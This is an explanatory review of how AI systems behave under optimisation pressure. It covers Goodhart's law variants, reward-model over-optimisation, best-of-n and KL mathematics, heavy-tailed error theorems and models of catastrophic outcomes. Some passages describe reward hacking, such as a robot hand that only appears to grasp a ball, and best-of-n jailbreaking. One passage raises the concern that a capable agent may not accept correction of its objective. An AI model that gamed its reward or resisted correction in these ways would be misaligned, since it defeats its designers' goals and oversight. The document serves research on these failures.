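# Robustness of AI Systems under Optimisation Pressure

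## Optimisation pressure, proxies and robustness

Optimisation is a search among many options for the ones that score highest on some measure. AI developers routinely do this when they train models to raise a score, have a model write many drafts and keep the best, or look for inputs on which a model fails. Robustness under optimisation pressure is the degree to which a system keeps working as its designers want when such a search becomes intense. A system that does well on ordinary cases may still lack this robustness, because an intense search usually finds unusual ones.

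*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example from school mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues had one language model write solutions and trained a second, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. To train the verifier, they drew 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. On new problems, they drew many solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. With models of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose as they drew more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. They suspect that a wider search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. With 3,200 solutions per problem, they did best by taking a vote among the answers of roughly the 30 highest-rated.

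Optimising too hard for a proxy can also make results worse when people are the judges. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to write summaries of Reddit posts that would score highly with another model. They optimised some models much harder than others for this score, then asked people to compare the results with summaries written by humans. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and eventually the score was negatively correlated with people's preferences.

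More recent evidence is mixed. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and programming. With one 8-billion-parameter scoring model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% to 39% as the number of answers to choose from grew from 32 to 8,192. On the problems where stronger selection reduced accuracy, it fell from 16% to 5%. A fall was expected in this group because it includes only problems with that pattern, but it is not visible in the average over all problems.

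Whether strongly optimised systems tend to be fragile seems to depend on the score being optimised and its errors. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the rise and later fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs. Yano and colleagues derive four possible patterns as the number of outputs grows: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise and then a fall, and a fall and then a rise. Since steady improvement is possible, the rise and fall can be inevitable only under some assumptions about the score and its errors. In *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a very simple case where the score equals the goal plus an error. The problem is mild if the error follows a normal distribution, but if it follows a power law with a thicker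 tail than the goal has, higher scores go with worse results among the very top scorers.

### The basic terms

The *true goal* is what the designers want, whether or not they can measure it. The *proxy* is the measurable score they optimise instead. For Cobbe and colleagues, the true goal was a correct solution and the proxy was the verifier's estimate of correctness. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for options that score highly on some measure, so keeping the best of 400 solutions applies more pressure than keeping the best of four. *Over-optimisation* is the range in which raising the proxy further reduces performance on the true goal. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by a route the designers did not intend.

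A *policy* is the rule a model or agent uses to choose its outputs or actions. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt.

A *reward model* is a model trained on comparisons to predict which outputs people, or a stand-in for them, prefer. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model by adding an output that gives a single number, r. They collected pairs of summaries in which a person had chosen the better one, and adjusted the model to reduce the loss −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference in scores into a probability. The finished model can score any summary, which makes it easy to optimise against, but its scores may be wrong for kinds of summary that no person compared.

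A reward model's score can differ from what its designers want in two ways. The model may mispredict which option a human would choose, and the human's choice may be wrong. In the summary project, researchers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a starker example of the second problem, in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

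*Robustness* is the term that needs the most care, because people often call a whole system robust. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications for Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) define a stated property of a stated system as robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. Claims of fragility need the same details. Without them, "this system is robust" means little, since a system can withstand one set of disturbances and fail under another. Alderson and Doyle think this mixture of robustness and fragility is typical of highly evolved technology and of living things.

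The larger summary reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues was much more robust to swapped roles than to changes in length. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model preferred the original 97% of the time. When editors improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, against 76% for human judges. Optimisation would quickly exploit the weakness on length, since making a summary longer is easy.

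### Measuring pressure

The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n*: draw n outputs from a policy and keep the one with the highest score. The number n measures the pressure well enough as long as nobody uses another method. To describe training on a similar scale, researchers turn to the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far an optimised policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀:

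KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from π.

KL divergence is measured in *nats* when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Hilton and Gao (2022) explain in a post for OpenAI that if someone keeps drawing outputs until one falls in a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. One nat corresponds to accepting only the best 37% of outputs, and ten nats to accepting only about the best one in 22,000.

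Best-of-n is a little like insisting on the top 1/n, which would give ln n. The exact value is slightly lower:

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

The formula for the KL divergence can be derived by giving each possible output a rank u, the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score below it. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over best-of-n draws, which is ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.

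So n = 16 gives about 1.8 nats and n = 1,000 gives about 5.9. The mathematics verifier peaked at 400 solutions, which corresponds to 5.0 nats. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws, because each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many. To apply stronger pressure, developers usually switch to reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself step by step to raise its reward.

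Many papers left out a condition on the formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n is, selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a move of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. It is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which is usually true of long texts but not of multiple-choice answers.

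A deeper problem is that KL divergence is hard to compare across methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that people rated best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally when both had reached the same average reward, even though the reinforcement-learning policy had moved further from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also moved much further in KL than best-of-n, both while performance improved and while it later declined. Best-of-n only picks among outputs that the starting policy already produces. Reinforcement learning changes the policy repeatedly, with each step building on the last, and some of the movement may have nothing to do with the score. A model that learned to open every answer with the same odd greeting could move several nats with no change in the proxy or the goal. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a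 great deal while adding little KL.

Hilton and Gao report that in settings such as summarisation they could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats by reinforcement learning before the true goal began to suffer. A best-of-60,000 search reaches about the same KL but does not apply the same optimisation pressure. KL gives orderly trends within one method, but the proxy score reached is probably a better yardstick for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n search looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted their results against proxy score.

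### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Suspicion of proxies is much older than reward models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people know *Goodhart's law* in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

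*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures the law describes into four types, according to what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs when selecting for a high proxy value also selects for errors in the proxy. If the proxy is the goal plus random noise, the options that score highest tend to have both a high true value and a favourable error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Its players may be better than average, but they will probably be worse than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It can be harmless on its own. If the noise is normally distributed, more selection still improves the true goal, but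 by less than the proxy predicts.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better. The model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, so the optimised policy produces very long ones that nobody wants, a behaviour they have also observed in real policies.

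*Causal Goodhart* occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. For example, if longer answers were better only because informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer adds length but no information. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for such interventions. Gao and colleagues also apply it to selection among existing answers, where they expect the effect to look much like regressional Goodhart.

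*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with aims of its own. In a story that may be legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues did not expect this variant in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and they warned that the trends they measured might not hold once models could do so. Models have become far more capable since, so that assumption now needs checking in each case.

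The variants often occur together, but the right fix depends on which one is causing the problem. Adding comparisons of very long answers would help a reward model trained without any, though it would not reduce noise in the judgements themselves. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in performance on the true goal mainly to the extremal variant, because regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise cannot cause a fall.

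### Where pressure acts, and on what kind of part

Training is the most familiar source of optimisation pressure. Developers choose a reward and adjust the policy to earn more of it. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy learns to write them and keeps writing them after training, when the reward model is no longer used.

A trained system can also apply optimisation pressure through its own search. In the mathematics system, the solution-writing model stayed the same between 400 draws and 3,200, so all the extra pressure fell on the verifier. An agent that compares plans by estimating how well each would turn out puts the same kind of pressure on its own estimates. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to choose one because it overestimated how well that plan would turn out.

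Optimisation pressure also comes from outside, from attackers and from testers who imitate them. They look for inputs on which a system fails, which is known as *adversarial search*, and can use the same methods as developers. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. The attacker makes many attempts and keeps whichever one succeeds. A safeguard against one source of pressure may not protect against another. For example, a limit on KL during training keeps the policy near its starting point, but attackers change the input rather than the policy.

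How a system responds also depends on how its parts came about. People specify *engineered* parts in advance, whereas *learned* parts come out of training without anyone specifying how they should work inside. Cobbe and colleagues' system had both. An ordinary calculator, written in code, did the sums that the model marked for it, while the model that wrote the solutions and the verifier that ranked them were both learned. Fixing small bugs in the calculator's code raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The verifier's inner workings were not written as code that could be fixed in this way. It worked well even when it was much smaller than the model whose solutions it ranked, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it often relied on fairly coarse rules of thumb, though they could not say which.

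Engineered parts also fail, but their makers can usually state the conditions they were built for. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design tolerance, a limit the user can look up. A reward model has no stated tolerance. Stiennon and colleagues found the limit of theirs by optimising against it at several strengths and having people judge when the summaries got worse.

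## Why selecting harder on an imperfect score can make results worse

Any proxy score U can be written as V + X, where V is an option's true value and X is the error in its score. A high U may come from a high V, a large positive X, or some of each. When selection is strong, most of the selected options reach their high scores in whichever of these ways is most likely to produce such scores. The effect of selecting harder therefore depends on how often very large errors occur and whether they are more common among good options or bad ones.

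### Normally distributed errors

In the mildest case, V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. To predict V from the score, find the multiple k for which the remainder, V − kU, is uncorrelated with U. This gives k = Cov(V, U)/Var(U), and because V and X are independent, Cov(V, U) is simply Var(V). Here the remainder is also independent of U, because the two are jointly normal and uncorrelated, so it averages zero at every score. The expected true value is therefore

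E[V | U] = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

This is the harmless kind of regressional Goodhart, in which the shortfall is a fixed proportion of the score. If V and X both have variance 1, the expected true value is half the score. The best of ten options will then have an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. For the best of 1,000, these averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. Selecting harder roughly doubles the gap between score and true value, but it also roughly doubles the true value.

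Normally distributed errors cannot come to dominate very high scores, because large errors become rare so quickly. Kwa and Thomas's essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* notes that among samples from a normal distribution that are at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are five or more above it. A very high score is therefore much more likely to combine a fairly high true value with a fairly large error than to come from either alone.

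### Rare but large errors

Things go differently when a score is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong. Let V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the score be exact for 999 options in 1,000 and 10 points too high for the remaining one, whatever its true value. This looks like an excellent proxy, since its correlation with true value is 0.95. The mean true value of the options that score above a threshold t is

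[0.999 φ(t) + 0.001 φ(t − 10)] / [0.999 Q(t) + 0.001 Q(t − 10)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Q(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above t.

| Score above | Options that pass | Share of these that are overrated | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 42 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 430 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 in 970 | 97% | 0.13 |
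| 8 | 1 in 1,020 | almost 100% | 0.06 |
| 12 | 1 in 44,000 | almost 100% | 2.4 |

Up to a threshold of 2, selection works almost as well as it would with a perfect score. But only about one option in 32,000 has a true value above 4, while one in 1,000 scores above 4 because of error. Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 removes the few options that are truly above 4 and hardly any of the overrated ones, so the remaining options are close to a random sample. If the errors were normal with the same variance, options scoring above 4 would have a mean true value of about 3.9 instead of 0.13. A designer who knew only the correlation, or only the size of a typical error, could not tell the two cases apart.

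Results improve again at still higher scores because this error is never more than 10. An option can score above 12 only if its true value is above 2 or, much less often, above 12 with no error. Results would not recover if errors had no upper limit and a heavy enough tail, because however high the threshold, an error large enough to reach it would be more common than a true value that high.

In this example, selecting too hard loses earlier gains, but the mean true value of the selected options never drops below 0, the average for unselected options. The mean stays at or above that average whenever the error is independent of the true value.

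### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of this contrast. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Two of their theorems consider keeping every option that scores above a threshold, assuming that V and the error X are independent. If the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential and V is unbounded, the mean of V among the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and V's tail is thinner by more than a factor of the threshold, that mean returns to the average of V over all options. They call this second outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

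Other theorems cover training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a safeguard developers usually add when they train a language model against a reward model. Training then maximises the average of U minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since U = V + X, the multiplier is e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If V and X are independent and their tails are as light as a normal distribution's, the factor e^(X/β) does not affect the distribution of V, so the policy does as well on V as if the designers had optimised V directly under the same penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that, under these conditions and if V has no upper limit, expected V grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero.

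With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, so it exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. A new policy that exceeds 10,000 once in 1,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves the same, raises the average reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. Exceeding a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the average by as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats in either case, so making the high rewards larger and rarer would not reduce it.

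This result does not require V and X to be independent. If V is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny change in V, so a policy can get an enormous reward while being no better than the starting policy. But the theorem only proves that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL, and a larger KL allows V to improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed target, where the easiest way to raise the average reward may be to make rare exploits more extreme.

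El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero and selecting harder is useless, while in the *strong* form it turns negative and selecting harder does harm. They get the weak form when the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. An exponential error that exceeds a given level does so by the same amount on average, whatever the level. Beyond a certain score, higher scores therefore give no further information about the goal, and the goal's average stays constant.

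With a power-law error, by contrast, the expected excess over a threshold grows with the threshold. If the error's density falls as x^(−β), with β above 3, an error known to exceed x does so by x/(β − 2) on average. Options with a low true value need a larger error to pass the threshold, so those that pass tend to overshoot it by more and end up at the top of the ranking. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options first rises, then falls sharply and finally returns to where it began.

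El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, in this bounded, power-law case, a designer needs to keep at least a share of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options to select safely, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. That means keeping almost half the options at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. Picking the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal instead, they estimate that a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to roughly the best one in 50 billion. The safe limit also depends on the goal's own distribution. In an example where the goal also followed a power law, selection began to do harm at about the best one in four million, although the square-root rule would have set the limit at one in 256.

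### Errors that depend on the true value

Nobody can observe V directly, so it is hard to test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues looked at the rewards instead, since light-tailed rewards usually mean light-tailed errors. They tested a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify.

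They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have moved 13 nats from the chat model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. In the heavy-tailed theorem, by contrast, a policy can gain enormous reward while moving very little from the original model. A stronger search might have found sequences that raised the reward more for a smaller move.

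If the errors really are light-tailed and independent of true value, over-optimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues had already found it in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors depend on true value. They also say that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested themselves.

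A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* had made much the same objection, calling the independence assumption too toy-like for most applications. The usual worry is extremal Goodhart, where a proxy fails in unusual situations. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike models of people outnumber actual people. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains extremely clever manipulation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in training, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score once a model's outputs become unusual.

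Kwa and Thomas agreed that independence was a strong assumption. They replied that others had already modelled how optimising one goal can damage another, and that they wanted to show that selection can fail even when errors are unrelated to value. They also expected similar results to hold under weaker assumptions, but this was partly wrong. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the theorem that light-tailed errors are safe can fail under a natural weakening of independence, which requires only that errors average zero at every true value.

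Suppose each option's true value, V, is standard normal, and its score is V plus an independent normal error with variance 4. As the selection threshold rises, the mean true value of the selected options rises without limit. If the error is removed from every option with V above 1 or below −1, the score becomes more accurate, but very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, so the mean true value cannot keep rising. Its limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because options with V close to 1 need slightly less error to reach a very high threshold, but their point still holds. Selection worked in the original case only because the score overrated excellent options as often as mediocre ones.

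Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence in two cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal with covariance c. The factor in the regression formula becomes

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c),

which is just Cov(V, U)/Var(U) again. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the factor positive. The correlation between score and goal among the top scorers still falls towards zero, but the goal itself keeps rising without limit. They call this the *benign* form. Dependence therefore does no lasting damage in the jointly normal case, provided that the score was positively correlated with the goal to begin with.

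Their second case has an exponential goal and a power-law error that tends to be large where the goal is small. Selecting harder then drives the expected goal towards zero, its lowest possible value, and Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for outcomes this bad. The expected goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, because in their model a thinner tail makes any given large error a clearer sign of a small goal. Watching for heavy tails is therefore not enough, since the way errors are linked to the goal can matter just as much.

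El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which selecting harder makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit. The score's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its distribution has a thicker tail for worse options. A designer who checked only the average and variance of the errors would find nothing wrong with the score.

They also simulated a simple recommender system to show how such errors might arise. Users' tastes drifted towards whatever the system had shown them, and the proxy underestimated how quickly. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the proxy's correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score achieved a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting achieved 56,539. The example is artificial, but many deployed systems also change the people whose reactions they are meant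 to predict.

### A fixed goal and a very capable agent

Another reader of Kwa and Thomas's essay objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that if optimisation only returns V to its average, the designers are just back where they started. Kwa and Thomas answered that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. They added that starting points differ, and that for a superintelligent system, the average over everything it could do might mean putting the world irreversibly into a random state.

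Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, develop a model of that possibility. A designer fixes a reward function over outcomes in advance. An agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. They judge the result against two reference values:

- *Contemporary value* is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
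- *Primordial value* is the best expected result when the fully capable agent maximises a reward function chosen with no such information. The robot would then do all it could to rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

Marklund and colleagues expect contemporary value to be much higher than primordial value, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two. Their main theorem concerns how much information the proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences for performance to reach that threshold:

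information ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ w).

Here v is the safety threshold and w is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. D(v ‖ w) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and w. The number p is how reliably, on average over the possible environments, a fully capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome if it tried.

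A simplified example from the paper shows why the result holds. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others, and few are safe. The outcomes are sorted at random into L groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer does not know which one, so the reward function has to rank a safe outcome first in enough of the groups. Beating chance by the required margin takes about D bits per group. Information about one group does not help with another, so the total is at least L × D bits, where L is 1/p. With less information, the attainable outcome that the agent ranks highest is too often unsafe, and the agent is capable enough to bring it about. Untrained policies are safer because, by assumption, they reach safe outcomes more often than a random choice would.

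With a threshold of 0.5 and a w of 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That is not an impossible amount, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. They suggest that for a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

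The independence assumption also matters here, because in the main theorem learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within known classes of equally good outcomes, and p becomes the chance of reaching a class instead of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny, but they assume that all the outcomes in a class are attainable in the same environments. If a capable agent could keep the lights on somehow in almost any environment, and all the ways of doing so were about equally good, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to D alone.

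The most important assumptions are that the objective never changes and that the agent is extremely capable. Designers can usually correct a reward function once they have seen it fail, and Marklund and colleagues accept that this works for any particular failure. They worry that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. But in their simplified world, a designer who could wait to see which group was attainable would need information only about that group, so the factor of 1/p would disappear. They consider continually updating the objective a promising solution, but leave open when it would work. Presumably, the designer would have to update the objective before the agent did something irreversible, and the agent would have to accept the correction.

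The agent in the theorem knows its environment perfectly and finds the best possible policy, and current systems fall well short of that. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly maximise any reward while in use. Marklund and colleagues note that some researchers worry such a model might still act as if it were maximising one, but leave the question of when it would be safe to future work. The theorem is good evidence that combining a fixed goal, perfect optimisation and too little information is dangerous, but much weaker evidence about systems that lack one of the three.

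They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. The agent starts from the best of the uninformed policies, and a KL penalty limits how far it can move away from them. However little information the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength lets the agent do better than contemporary value. The only substantial condition is that some of the starting policies must sometimes turn out better than others.

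The reason is closely related to the regression formula. When optimisation is very weak, the change in true value is proportional to the covariance between proxy and true value across the starting policies, so even a slightly informative proxy helps at first. The theorem does not show where to stop or how large the gain is, and the gain could be too small to notice.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, uses reference values that are easier to interpret. The *baseline value* is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the game Minecraft, this might mean filling the world with random blocks where players had built a city. An agent's performance is catastrophic to degree η, between 0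 and 1, if it has lost at least that fraction of the distance from baseline to orthogonal value. In the paper's small grid world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scored 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree one half. A robot that knocks over a vase does only a little harm on this scale. If the starting policy is itself harmless, the outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic may involve no loss on this scale.

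### Locating the breaking point in advance

If moderate optimisation helps and extreme optimisation may do harm, designers need to know where the harm begins. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that they cannot know this beforehand. Nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system exactly, or therefore calculate the distribution of the proxy's errors. Training adds more errors because data are finite and no model satisfies its training objective perfectly. According to the theorems, the outcome depends on the tails of these errors, which designers cannot observe. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, and it treats the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default without one.

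The first part of this argument is persuasive. In the rare-error example, a designer who examined 500 options at random would probably see a perfect score and no sign of trouble. The claim about the default is weaker, because not knowing the tail of the errors is different from knowing that it is heavy. Maier and colleagues expect the worst because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained. That is reasonable for a very broad goal but less so for a narrow one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious about the same mechanisms. It holds that a correlation observed beforehand does not show that maximising a proxy will maximise the goal, but that these mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always hurts. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

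Even if designers could not predict the point where harder selection starts to make results worse, they may be able to notice it, as Stiennon and colleagues did by having people judge the summaries. Such checks work only while people can still judge the results and reverse mistakes. The concern about very capable agents is that one or both of these conditions will fail.

Setting a limit on optimisation requires some idea of where harm begins, but it need not require knowledge of the tail. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points to a later result by Cassidy Laidlaw that limits the gap between proxy and true reward using a different measure of movement, the chi-squared divergence. This is the average, over the starting policy's outputs, of the squared relative change in each output's probability. Even if the error has a heavy tail, its average can rise by at most its standard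 deviation under the starting policy times the square root of this divergence. The policy that earned rewards above 10,000 once in 1,000 outputs moved only 0.02 nats in KL, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million, so a limit on chi-squared divergence would rule it out. Such a limit also rules out making any very rare output much more common, so the commenter expects it to be useful only when the starting policy is already capable.

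## Measured over-optimisation of learned reward models

To measure over-optimisation, researchers must score outputs against the true goal at many levels of optimisation pressure. Paying people to do this is expensive, because detecting small differences in quality takes many judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model's scores in place of human judgements, and many later experiments have done the same.

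### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true goal. It had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and marked the response with the higher gold score as better. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

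The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size difference mimics the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single question vary erratically, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

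### The fitted curves

On average, the gold score rises and then falls smoothly as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured the movement by d, the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the gain in gold score is close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement.

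Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, values chosen for illustration rather than measured. The gain is then d − 0.2d², and its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5. The gold score peaks there, at 6.25 nats, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Draws needed | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
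| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3.2 | 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

With these values, nearly all the benefit comes from the first 150 draws. Losing the whole gain through best-of-n would take about 200 billion draws, so it would not happen in practice. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n. One of the over-optimised policies in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had moved about 250 nats.

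The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). The whole gain is therefore lost at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. The formula probably fails when d is very small, since it implies an infinitely steep initial improvement. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried either fitted worse or were worse at predicting results at larger divergences.

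"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the gold scores well in a new experiment with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data, which is easy to achieve. The paper found no equally reliable formula for the proxy scores, which are the only scores a developer normally sees during optimisation.

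### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were more robust. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size and let only β fall as size increased. The best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of α²/(4β), so halving β alone would double that peak.

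More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training once on 8,000 comparisons improved the results substantially, while training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. Above the minimum, α and β varied less regularly with data than with model size, so Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how much additional data helped.

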